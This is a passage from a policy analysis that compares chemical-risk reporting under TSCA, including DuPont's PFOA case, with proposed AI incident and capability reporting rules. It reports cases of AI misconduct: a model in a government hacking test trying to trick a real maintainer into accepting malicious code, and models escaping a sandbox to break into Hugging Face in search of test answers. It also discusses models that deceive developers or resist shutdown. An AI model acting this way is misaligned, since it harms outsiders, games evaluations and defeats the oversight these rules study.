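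On October 30 the government refused to release the main documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it held back, which came to 30 records and 60 pages:

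- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" that could use a model before its public release.

The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relied on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, on the confidentiality of internal deliberations, and, for the partner lists, on commercial secrecy. As of November 6, the framework was still unpublished, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

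There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. A thief could use the names of trusted partners to learn which companies had early access to a model that is very good at hacking. The questions in the government's hacking test also need to stay secret. It is harder to see why a developer should not know how to apply, how long a review takes or what officials may do with its data. The government said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

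The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. A large company that has read the rules can plan its next model around them, while a smaller one has to guess whether it will need to take part.

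### Three reasons for secrecy

TSCA's rules on confidentiality claims mainly concern trade secrets. An AI notice may contain information that is dangerous for two other reasons, each of which calls for a different test.

A developer may have trade secrets, such as a better way to train a model or a better mix of data, and it loses money if a rival learns them. The developer can give up trade secret protection whenever it likes, for example by publishing a paper.

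A notice might describe where a developer stores a model's weights and which employees can copy them. A thief could use that description to steal the weights, which may harm the public as well as the company. The developer should therefore not be free to publish the description just because it no longer minds the commercial risk.

A test report may include the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, or a working step in making a pathogen. This information could help someone cause harm even if it has no commercial value.

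Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding most of an AI notice than for withholding a chemical's structure. A skilled rival who learns the structure knows what to make, but an AI notice would not include the model's weights. A rival who learns that a training run used 10^26 operations still needs the chips, data and methods. Details of the data and methods deserve stronger protection, since they could save a rival months of experiments.

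A regulator also has to look at the fields together, because someone may be able to work out one from the others. The model in the earlier example used 9 × 10^25 operations and had 10^12 parameters. If the developer published both numbers, anyone could estimate how much text it was trained on:

9 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^13 tokens.

Hiding the number of tokens would then achieve nothing. The public version could instead give compute as a range, such as "between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26", much like a generic chemical name.

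### A sample notice, field by field

The table sorts the fields of a possible AI notice into three levels of access. The staff who review the notice can read "regulator only" fields. Only a few named officials can read "restricted" fields, and only on secure computers.

| Field | Access | Reason for secrecy | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and an identifying number for the model | Public | None | — |
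| Dates of the training run | Regulator only | Trade secret | At release, or one year after the run |
| Training compute | Public as a range, with the exact figure for the regulator only | Trade secret | After two years |
| Architecture, data and training methods | Regulator only | Trade secret | After two years, unless renewed |
| Dangerous abilities tested and whether the model crossed each threshold | Public at release | None after release | — |
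| Tests not run, with reasons | Public at release | None after release | — |
| Prompts and outputs that show how to cause harm | Restricted | Could help cause harm | No fixed date, with a review every two years |
| Location and protection of the weights | Restricted | Security of the weights | When the developer publishes or deletes the weights |
| Date, type and effects of an incident | Public after 30 days | Security, while the developer responds | After 30 days |
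| The flaw that caused an incident | Restricted | Security or potential harm | When the developer has fixed it and disclosure is safe |

Test results are the hardest field to classify as public or restricted. Suppose a model helps testers with a difficult step in making a pathogen. The public version of the report could state that the model crossed the developer's threshold for biological weapons, and give the number of testers and the time they had. Only the restricted version would include the step and the prompts, so the public would learn about the danger without learning how to exploit it.

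Publishing even the bare result helps criminals identify which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking. The regulator should therefore be able to delay publication for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to give the developer time to strengthen its safeguards. This risk is a weaker reason for permanent secrecy, because customers, other developers and governments also need to know what the model can do.

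A model that stays inside the company needs another exception. The regulator would hold its test results without publishing them, but could publish a short summary if the developer used the model for more than six months without releasing it. Otherwise a developer could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never releasing the model.

### What a claim should have to show

A developer that claims a trade secret should have to name the field, explain how a rival could use it and state who outside the company already knows it. EPA asks for similarly specific facts and does not accept a bare statement that disclosure would hurt the business. Ten years of protection would be far too long for most AI secrets because developers replace their models so quickly. Two years is a more sensible starting point, and a developer could renew the claim if the method was still in use and rivals had not found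 it.

A developer that claims confidentiality to protect its model weights should describe the kind of attack that disclosure would make easier. The claim should last as long as the weights need protection, but the developer should confirm it every year. The developer should also have to separate the details of its defenses from their results. For example, the building where it stores the weights would stay restricted information, but the fact that someone copied them in March should not.

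A developer that claims confidentiality because information could help someone cause harm should identify the harmful act and show that the information adds something to what is already public. Commercial loss should not count as harm for this kind of claim. The regulator should be able to restrict the information even if the developer makes no claim. These claims should not lapse automatically because, although a jailbreak may become harmless once every affected developer has fixed the flaw, a method for making a pathogen may remain dangerous for decades.

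Developers could use any of these grounds to hide something embarrassing, as the company with the "highly unusual" health effect tried to do. The rules for the Toxics Release Inventory suggest some protections. A senior executive should sign each confidentiality claim, a knowingly false claim should carry a fine, and the public copy should show the length of each redaction and the reason for it. Readers could then at least tell whether a developer had hidden two paragraphs of its notice or forty pages.

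An AI regulator could probably review every claim. The 40 major models a year in the earlier example would produce 400 claims if each notice contained ten, while EPA has received about 2,850 cases a year since 2016, many with several claims each. The regulator should also have to decide claims by a deadline. If it missed the deadline on a trade secret claim, the information could become public after a further 30 days unless the developer went to court. Harmful information and information about the security of weights should stay secret even if the regulator missed its deadline, because a mistaken disclosure could not be undone.

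Qualified outsiders could see more than the general public, as states and health professionals can under the amended TSCA. A university biologist who signed a confidentiality agreement might check whether a developer's pathogen tests were sound, without publishing detailed results. This would give the regulator a second opinion on the fields that most need one and make it harder for the developer to slant its public summary.

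## The duty to report evidence of danger

Pellworth's premanufacture notice covers what the company knew when it filed, plus anything it learned during the review. If a rat study three years later produces evidence that the chemical is dangerous, Pellworth must send EPA a substantial risk notice under section 8(e) of TSCA. This duty has no end date, and it applies to old chemicals on the Inventory as well as new ones.

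Under section 8(e), a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately inform" EPA when it learns something that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that people or the environment face a substantial risk of harm from the chemical. The only exception is if the company actually knows that EPA has already been adequately informed.

The duty took effect on January 1, 1977, and did not depend on an EPA rule. In 1978, EPA issued guidance explaining how it reads the law, which it republished with changes in the Federal Register (2003). EPA says that the guidance, unlike the duty itself, is not binding.

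Section 8(e) can apply to Pellworth before it files a premanufacture notice, because the guidance treats product research as a commercial purpose. The research exemption means the company doesn't have to file the notice, but it must still report an alarming result. However, section 8(e) doesn't require anyone to run tests or search for dangers.

### When a company knows

Under the guidance, a company has information as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it does. If a junior toxicologist at Pellworth reads the rat results on a Monday, the reporting period starts that day, even if her managers hear about them a month later. The company also counts as having any information that a prudent person in its position would be expected to have, so it can't avoid the duty by leaving the laboratory's report unopened.

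The toxicologist also has a personal duty to report. Pellworth can take over that duty by setting up an internal procedure that specifies what staff must report, to whom, and the penalties for not reporting. Pellworth must then tell her in writing what it decided and, if it decides not to report, that she has a legally protected right to go to EPA herself. The officials in charge of reporting remain personally liable.

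### What counts as a substantial risk

Under the guidance, a company considers how serious an effect is and how likely it is to occur. For cancer, birth defects, mutations, death and serious or prolonged incapacity, the chemical's presence in commerce is enough evidence of exposure. For other effects, the company also needs evidence of significant exposure or the potential for it. The company may not weigh the product's benefits or the cost of restricting it.

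The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, but it should "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical". The table applies the guidance to Pellworth's hardener.

| What Pellworth learns | Must it report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early results of a rat study link the hardener to tumors | Yes, within 30 days | The effect is serious, and the company should not wait for certainty |
| A worker dies, and the evidence strongly implicates the hardener | Yes, within 30 days | One case is enough |
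| A tank bursts and seriously threatens a town with a chemical linked to cancer | Yes, by telephone at once | This is an emergency |
| Several workers feel dizzy | Probably not | The effect is too mild on its own |
| Several workers feel dizzy, and an early experiment shows nerve damage | Yes, within 30 days | The dizziness may be a first sign of something worse |
| A test on cells suggests that the hardener damages DNA | Borderline | The company may consider whether other evidence supports the result |
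| The hardener turns up in groundwater | Borderline | It depends on the amount, the known hazards and who may drink the water |
| A scientific journal reports that the hardener causes tumors | No | The information is already public |

EPA did set some numerical limits. One is for log P, a measure of how much more readily a chemical dissolves in fat than in water. A log P above about 4.4 suggests that the chemical builds up strongly in living things, and Pellworth would have to report such a value if exposure could be widespread and the chemical had any non-trivial harmful effect. The hardener's estimated log P of 4 is below the limit, but the true value could be 5. A company with only an estimate can therefore be unsure whether it has to report, even when the limit is a number.

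### How "immediately" became 30 days

In 1978 EPA interpreted "immediately" in section 8(e) as within 15 working days, or about three weeks. In 2003 it extended this to 30 calendar days. Companies had asked for more time, and federal paperwork rules discourage agencies from requiring a written response in under 30 days without good reason. EPA acknowledged that section 8(e) gave it such a reason, but judged from experience that the extra days would do little harm.

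The 30-day deadline also applies to important follow-up information. EPA kept a separate rule for emergencies that requires the company to telephone EPA or the National Response Center (which takes reports of spills) as soon as it knows. The separate deadlines make sense because a spill may require action within hours, whereas EPA is unlikely to act on a rat study within a month.

### The cost of an unclear standard

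When EPA proposed changes to its guidance in 1993, 49 companies and trade associations commented. They wanted "bright lines" between routine releases of a chemical and reportable ones, and suggested a decision tree. EPA adopted some of their wording and let companies use existing safety limits, such as those for drinking water, to rule out a report. But it had suspended its guidance on environmental contamination in June 1991 and did not replace it until June 2003, so for 12 years companies had a duty to report without EPA's explanation of how it applied to contamination.

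The guidance is out of date again. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a 2026 filing on the paperwork section 8(e) requires, acknowledges this and promises a new draft for comment in 2026. The manufacturer 3M had complained that parts of the guidance were confusing, including how to report results from newer test methods. Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026) reported that lawyers hoped EPA would clear up the ambiguities.

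An unclear standard can lead companies to report too little or too much. A company that fears bad publicity can decide that one worrying study doesn't "reasonably support" a conclusion of risk. Companies did withhold reportable findings. DuPont stayed silent about an older PFAS, and EPA's 1991 audit program brought in late filings from other companies. A more cautious company may file anything that might qualify, since EPA puts the cost of a filing at only about $5,000. Most of that pays for roughly 50 hours of managers' time, largely to review the data and decide whether section 8(e) applies.

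Nobody has published a count of how many filings are merely precautionary. EPA received an average of 552 filings a year from 2022 to 2024, compared with 343 in its previous estimate. The increase could reflect more testing, more caution or more danger. About 35 companies a year submit filings, an average of 16 each. EPA says that nearly all filings come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests. Some smaller companies may also not know about the duty.

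### What EPA did with the notices

EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025. It screens each one to decide whether it needs a closer look, but the screening is not a risk assessment and does not consider exposure or other toxicity data on the chemical. EPA estimates that it spends about seven hours on each notice, including processing and answering questions. That comes to nearly 4,000 hours a year, or the work of about two full-time employees.

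The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) reported that EPA had almost stopped publishing the notices. The agency posted 481 on ChemView, its public database, in 2017 and 569 in 2018. The Intercept found only one posted after that. EPA counted two, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021).

EPA (2022) said it stopped posting the notices because the one employee who posted them, largely by hand, had retired in December 2018. Colleagues who might have taken over were busy publishing information on new chemicals. The Intercept reported that EPA had also moved some of the staff who entered the notices to a tool that lets companies track their own applications. EPA admitted giving the tool priority but denied specially shifting money to it. The law doesn't require EPA to publish the notices,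 so it broke no deadline by stopping. The public could still request copies from its document center.

Publication resumed on January 25, 2022. Earlier that month Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which represents government whistleblowers, had sued for the notices under FOIA.

Published counts of the backlog differ widely. The Intercept reported at least 1,240 notices, and PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022) put the number above 1,300. In November 2022, EPA (2022) announced that it had published more than 3,300 from January 2019 to December 20, 2021. That is about 1,100 a year, twice the annual number of filings EPA counted in the following years, so EPA's figure may include follow-up documents.

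It is less clear whether EPA's own scientists used the notices. Two of them told The Intercept that the notices went into a "black hole", an internal database that was hard to search, and that nobody evaluated them. They thought some chemical assessments had probably reached the wrong conclusion as a result. EPA replied that staff screened every notice and routinely used them in assessments, but admitted that parts of the database were "cumbersome". Both accounts could be partly true, because an agency can screen a notice on arrival and still fail to find it later when someone assesses a similar chemical.

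EPA could also overlook notices it had published. Between 2006 and 2013, DuPont sent it 16 notices about GenX, a PFAS the company had introduced to replace an older one. The notices reported laboratory studies linking GenX to cancer and reproductive problems. EPA appeared to be unaware of the notices in 2016, according to The Intercept, although they were on ChemView. In October 2021, EPA released toxicity assessments based largely on those notices. By then, GenX had reached the drinking water of more than 1 million people in North Carolina.

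EPA says that many notices contain sparse or very early data, often on chemicals not yet in commercial production. It also says that preparing a notice has led companies to warn workers, change labels or stop production, but does not say how often. A reporting duty can therefore do some good even when the regulator does nothing with the report.

### Incidents and capabilities in AI rules

Section 8(e) applies to evidence of danger whether or not anyone has been hurt, while most AI rules apply only after something has gone wrong. The table compares three situations in which nobody has been hurt yet.

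| Rule | Deadline | Someone steals the weights | The developer loses control of a model | A test reveals a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | No | No, unless the model deceives its developer | No |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Probably as SB 53 | Probably as SB 53 | Probably as SB 53 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, within 5 days | Only if serious harm or disruption follows | No |
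| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53. Two, unauthorized access to weights and loss of control, count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* adds that the deception must increase catastrophic risk.

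SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 reports can be very short. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, they must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. EPA's guidance calls for more, including the source of the information and a summary of the supporting technical data.

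New York's definition probably has the same limits, because the RAISE Act is otherwise close to SB 53.

According to Kodama and Chen, the EU Code gives companies two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These follow-ups make a short first deadline more reasonable, because companies can report before they know the cause.

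The FRONTIER Act has almost the same four categories as SB 53, but the U.S. House text does not require death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovery.

Only the AI Incident Reporting Act treats a capability found in testing as reportable in itself. The House of Representatives text covers help with cyberattacks and weapons. It also covers the ability to greatly speed up AI research, but only if the model shows this "when unprompted". A model that did the same work only when researchers asked would apparently not be reportable, although it could speed up AI progress just as much.

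The bill is the closest of these rules to section 8(e) and has the same difficulty with borderline cases. A developer must report within seven days after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity "has occurred". That wording suits a theft better than an ability, which may emerge gradually over months of testing. The bill also doesn't say whose knowledge counts. If managers argue for three weeks about a tester's alarming result, the developer could claim that the seven days began only when the argument ended. EPA's rule about employees would prevent this.

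The bill could also produce many precautionary reports. Almost any new frontier model might speed up some kind of cyberattack, and the bill makes no exception for information the government already has, so a cautious developer might file after every test. The commerce secretary would have to write guidelines that reduce ambiguity, perhaps by naming tests and scores, as EPA did with its safety limits. But those guidelines would need frequent updates, because a score considered alarming this year may be ordinary for the next generation of models.

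The rules also differ on whether anyone must read the reports. The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to review every report from a developer. The AI Incident Reporting Act has no such requirement, though the secretary would have to pass the most urgent reports to congressional leaders. By January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

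### Near misses and staged tests

The AI Incident Reporting Act's near-miss clause applies when an incident was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but was avoided "only because of" something unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The bill's examples are a third party's actions, a user's lack of skill or intent to do harm, and other luck.

If a thief reached the server that holds a model's weights but failed to copy them because the connection dropped, the developer would have to report this under the near-miss clause. That clause would not apply if the developer's own alarm had cut the thief off, but another clause covers unauthorized access and attempted thefts that could have succeeded.

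This is a sensible way to find weak defenses before someone exploits them. But the word "only" gives the developer a reason to credit its own safeguards. If a filter stopped part of an attack and luck stopped the rest, the developer could say that luck was not the only cause and file nothing. A rule that covered any near miss in which luck played a substantial part would be harder to avoid, but it would require more reports.

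The bill also excludes some behavior seen in tests. Developers often set up artificial situations to see whether a model will deceive them or resist being shut down. If they had to report every bad result, they would have a reason to run fewer of these tests. The exclusion has three conditions:

- the behavior arose solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it
- the model was not in production deployment
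- the behavior does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment.

The third condition is the hardest to judge, because developers run such tests largely to learn how a model might behave in deployment. A developer could call almost any result an artifact of the test. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have a broader exclusion for deception and no equivalent of the third condition. Under TSCA, by contrast, a rat study that Pellworth designed to look for tumors is a standard reason to file.

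The exclusion applies only to the clause on models that try to escape human control. It doesn't cover dangerous capabilities, so a developer would still have to report a model if a test designed to check whether it could help make a weapon showed that it could.

### A test case from July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the models acted against real people and organizations. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse.

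AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, it found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the runs within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm.

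None of the five rules would have required AISI to report, because they place the duty on developers. Suppose AISI gave Anthropic the full facts on July 29 and all the rules had been in force for Mythos 5.

| Rule | Would Anthropic have to report? | By when |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, since nobody was injured and the model did not deceive Anthropic | August 13, if it did qualify |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reasons | August 1, if it did qualify |
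| EU Code of Practice | Probably not, since the most serious attempts failed | August 3, if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Possibly, as a loss of control | August 1 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably | August 5 |

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control". Mythos 5 acted against outsiders for about three days without AISI's approval or knowledge, which most people would call a loss of control. But AISI stressed that the model did not break out of its secure test environment, and staff could shut it down as soon as they noticed. Anthropic could reasonably argue either way, so the under secretary would need to define the term before a similar case arose.

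Three parts of the AI Incident Reporting Act might apply. The first covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems. Anthropic might argue that the Act excludes this as test behavior, but that argument looks weak because AISI designed the test to measure hacking on a simulated network and did not expect the models to target outsiders. AISI did say it saw no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing, which supports Anthropic on the third condition for the exclusion, but the exclusion requires all three conditions.

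The clause on hacking ability might also require a report, and the test exclusion doesn't apply to it. The near-miss clause fits the facts closely, because the developer's filters were off and a third party stopped the worst attempt. Anthropic could still dispute that the malicious code would have posed the serious risk to national security or public safety that the clause requires. OpenAI would have to answer the same questions about its model's two actions.

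AISI chose to disclose the case, but another evaluator might not have. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident, but the under secretary would not have to review the report. Similarly, under TSCA, an outside scientist who finds that a chemical is dangerous has no duty to tell EPA. Scientists, unions and others can send voluntary notices, but EPA received only about five a year from 2022 to 2024. Requiring AI evaluators to report evidence of danger would alert the government sooner, but developers might respond by letting fewer outsiders test their models.

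## Why firms under-report and how it is detected

Congress created the duty to report substantial risks partly because manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers they knew about. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* cites vinyl chloride as an example. Failing to report such risks has been illegal since 1977, but a company might still avoid running a test, decide that a bad result doesn't qualify, report it late or hide it.

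| Behavior | What Pellworth might do | Is it legal under TSCA? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not testing | Skip a rat study | Usually | A list of tests not run, with reasons |
| Reading the duty narrowly | Find tumors in rats, but decide that older studies outweigh them | No, if EPA's reading of the law is right | A review of results the company judged not reportable |
| Delaying | Debate the result for eight months before filing | No, after 30 days | Dated laboratory records |
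| Concealing | Conclude that it must report, and keep quiet | No | An employee, a lawsuit or an inspection |

The law article *Commons Ignorance* argues that environmental law encourages companies to stay silent as well as to skip tests, because it regulates them more heavily when they assess the harm they may cause.

Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company read the reporting requirement narrowly or concealed a result. In both cases, EPA does not receive the study, and the company can always say that it considered the result and judged it unimportant. EPA's best-known case under section 8(e) raised this problem.

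### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont's Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, made Teflon-related products and began using PFOA, a PFAS chemical, in 1951. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005) gives EPA's account of what the company knew. Nakayama was EPA's head of enforcement, so this is one side's version, but it relies heavily on DuPont's own documents.

3M, DuPont's PFOA supplier, told DuPont in March 1981 that some rat pups in a study had damaged eyes. (Later studies did not reproduce the damage.) DuPont tested the blood of eight pregnant employees. One woman had 0.078 parts per million of PFOA in her blood, and the blood in her baby's umbilical cord had 0.055, so the chemical had crossed the placenta. DuPont's record described the baby as normal. In March 1982 the company told EPA that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats but did not mention the human result.

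DuPont also tested local drinking water, and in 1984 it found PFOA in the public supplies of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio. In June 1991 it set its own safety guideline for drinking water at 1 part per billion, and two months later it measured 3.9 parts per billion at a home tap on the Lubeck system. DuPont had mentioned PFOA in Lubeck's wells in a 1990 filing with EPA's waste program, but EPA later said the wording gave the impression of a past leak that DuPont had dealt with by buying the wells.

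In 1997, EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's waste permit. DuPont replied but left out the 1981 blood test result. In January 2000, a DuPont lawyer wrote to General Electric that DuPont had considered whether PFOA in the environment was reportable under section 8(e) and had decided it was not.

The findings surfaced through a lawsuit. DuPont gave the blood record to opposing lawyers in September 2000, while defending itself over contamination from the plant. Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action against the company, sent the record and the water results to EPA on March 6, 2001, almost 20 years after the blood test.

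EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. That September Bilott sent the agency blood results for 12 people living near the plant, with PFOA levels from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5. DuPont then gave EPA 41 boxes of documents, in which EPA found three more rat studies, from 1997, that it thought the company should have reported.

DuPont argued that the human result only confirmed the rat data it had already submitted. EPA exempts information that corroborates a well-established effect. But according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, written in about 1994, a study had to be nearly a duplicate to qualify, with the same species and dose levels, so a result in women would be very unlikely to qualify on the basis of rat data.

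The two sides settled in December 2005, so no judge decided the question. DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on two projects, one to study whether its products break down into PFOA and one to make school chemistry safer. EPA (2005) called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under any environmental law. Seven of the eight counts alleged violations of section 8(e). DuPont said the settlement closed the matter "without any admission of liability", according to ENR, a construction trade magazine.

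The law in theory allowed a much larger penalty. For the blood result alone, EPA calculated a maximum of

(5,709 days × $25,000) + (1,495 days × $27,500) = $183.8 million.

Nakayama explains why EPA accepted so much less. No judge had ever imposed the full daily maximum for a section 8(e) violation. If a judge had found that the missing result did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the agency's penalty policy would have cut the figure to one-thirtieth, about $6.1 million. A five-year limit on penalizing old violations could have reduced the original figure to $16.6 million or ruled out a penalty entirely. DuPont paid about $1,400 for each day that the blood result went unreported, and the payment also settled the other seven counts.

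### The 1991 audit program

DuPont had settled with EPA over section 8(e) once before, in 1996, through a program that offered companies reduced penalties for late reports. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that some companies were "wrongly discounting" serious findings. They dismissed tumors in animals because other evidence seemed reassuring, or birth defects because the mothers had also been ill. Some discounted toxic effects of chemicals still under research because they believed nobody was exposed.

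Companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation, which the agency denied. They also said the penalties were so high that they were afraid to search their own files. This fear was reasonable because, as *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* points out, a toxicologist who finds an old memo while clearing out a cabinet can create a duty to report it.

Under the program, a company searched its files and paid $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other late study, up to $1 million. In return, EPA waived any further penalty for reporting those studies late. The original agreement treated each study as a violation, but EPA later changed it so that companies neither admitted nor denied a violation.

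About 125 companies registered, and they had submitted thousands of studies by the end of the main phase in October 1992. Even 2,000 studies would average 16 per company. According to Nakayama, several companies paid the full $1 million. At the program's rates, each must have submitted at least 67 late studies, or at least 167 if none involved effects in humans.

This response suggests that many large companies had been failing to report findings that EPA wanted, probably for years. It is weaker evidence that companies deliberately hid findings, because EPA and the industry had understood the duty differently. Companies also had a reason to submit studies they weren't sure they had to report, because paying $6,000 was better than risking a penalty of up to $25,000 a day. EPA may therefore have received some studies that the law did not require.

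A later settlement produced a similar result at a single company. In 1998 EPA charged Hewlett-Packard with several TSCA violations, including failure to file a premanufacture notice. The company agreed to audit its other sites under a settlement that capped its total liability for whatever it found at $600,000. The audit led to nine substantial risk notices. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* states that each would have been a million-dollar case without the cap. That estimate looks high, since no section 8(e) settlement had exceeded $1 million before the DuPont case.

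### Why nobody knows the rate

The rate of under-reporting is the number of findings that companies withheld divided by the number they should have reported, and neither case provides both numbers. DuPont is one company, and its case became known because a lawsuit happened to expose its files. The audit program counted studies that participating companies chose to submit, some of which may not have been reportable. It missed any studies those companies left out and any held by companies that did not join.

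EPA's count of substantial risk notices doesn't measure under-reporting either, because it covers only the findings that companies reported. According to Nakayama, filings rose after the complaint against DuPont. Companies may have been holding findings back before then, or they may have begun reporting more borderline findings as a precaution.

To estimate how often firms under-report, inspectors would have to choose companies at random, read all their test results and decide which results the law covered. That would be a huge job in the chemical industry. It is more realistic for AI because a regulator could inspect every frontier developer, though developers that expected an inspection might write less down.

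### When withholding pays

A company that thinks only about money will withhold a finding when

gain from withholding > chance of detection × penalty.

Nobody knows the real chance of detection, but suppose it is 30 percent. A single $1 million penalty then deters only gains below $300,000. If the penalty is $2 million a day and the company stays silent for 90 days, the total is $180 million, which deters gains of up to $54 million.

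The gain from hiding a dangerous capability could easily be larger. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day, reporting the finding would delay its release by 30 days, and half the delayed sales would go to competitors. The developer would lose $75 million by reporting. To deter withholding, the regulator would have to raise the total penalty to $250 million, or keep it at $180 million and raise the chance of detection to about 42 percent.

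These figures assume that the regulator collects the maximum penalty. DuPont paid less than 6 percent of the maximum for its most serious count. If an AI regulator recovered the same share of $180 million, it would collect about $10 million, and the threat would deter only violations that gain a firm less than about $3 million.

Daily penalties can also discourage a company from reporting late. A developer that comes forward after 90 days may face a certain penalty of $180 million, while one that stays silent has a 70 percent chance of paying nothing. A lower penalty for voluntary late reports would reduce the incentive to stay silent.

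A developer caught hiding a danger may lose customers and be sued by people the model harmed, in addition to being fined. For a large company, these losses can far exceed any fine. But fear for its reputation can also lead a company to hide a finding. The managers who decide whether to report may ignore the company's interests if their bonuses depend on the launch and they expect to leave before anyone finds out.

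### Penalties in AI rules

The table applies the same assumptions, 90 days of silence and a 30 percent chance of detection, to a single failure to report.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Total after 90 days | Gains it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Up to $300,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | $1 million per violation per day | $90 million | Up to $27 million |
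| AI Incident Reporting Act | $2 million for each day | $180 million | Up to $54 million |
| TSCA section 8(e), 2004 rate | $32,500 per day | $2.9 million | Up to $880,000 |

SB 53, the only AI rule in the table already in force, has by far the weakest penalty. Even if a prosecutor found several violations in one case, $1 million each would be a small sum for a large developer. The penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, sets no fine for smaller frontier developers that fail to report an incident.

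### The first allegation under SB 53

Six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The case shows how a developer can read its own commitments narrowly, although it concerns safeguards rather than a missing report. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated it "high" risk for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. The company's safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding, calls for extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

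OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it had concluded from tests and the judgment of its own experts that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led a benchmark for completing tasks independently.

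The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and explained that interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. A regulator could reduce such disputes by requiring developers to ask for a ruling on unclear wording before they release a model.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more serious event that SB 53 did not require it to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company was testing its models' hacking ability with their safety filters off. The models found a flaw in an internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the test answers. The break-in fell outside SB 53 partly because the law excludes behavior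 in this kind of evaluation.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test. OpenAI said it had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities. In the DuPont case, too, someone outside both the company and the agency brought the findings to EPA. But when a dangerous capability stays inside a laboratory, there is no victim who could notice it.

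According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping their test environments. The other developers may have had no escapes, failed to notice them, or chosen not to disclose them. A regulator that punished only companies whose escapes it heard about would penalize the more open ones.

### Employees who speak up

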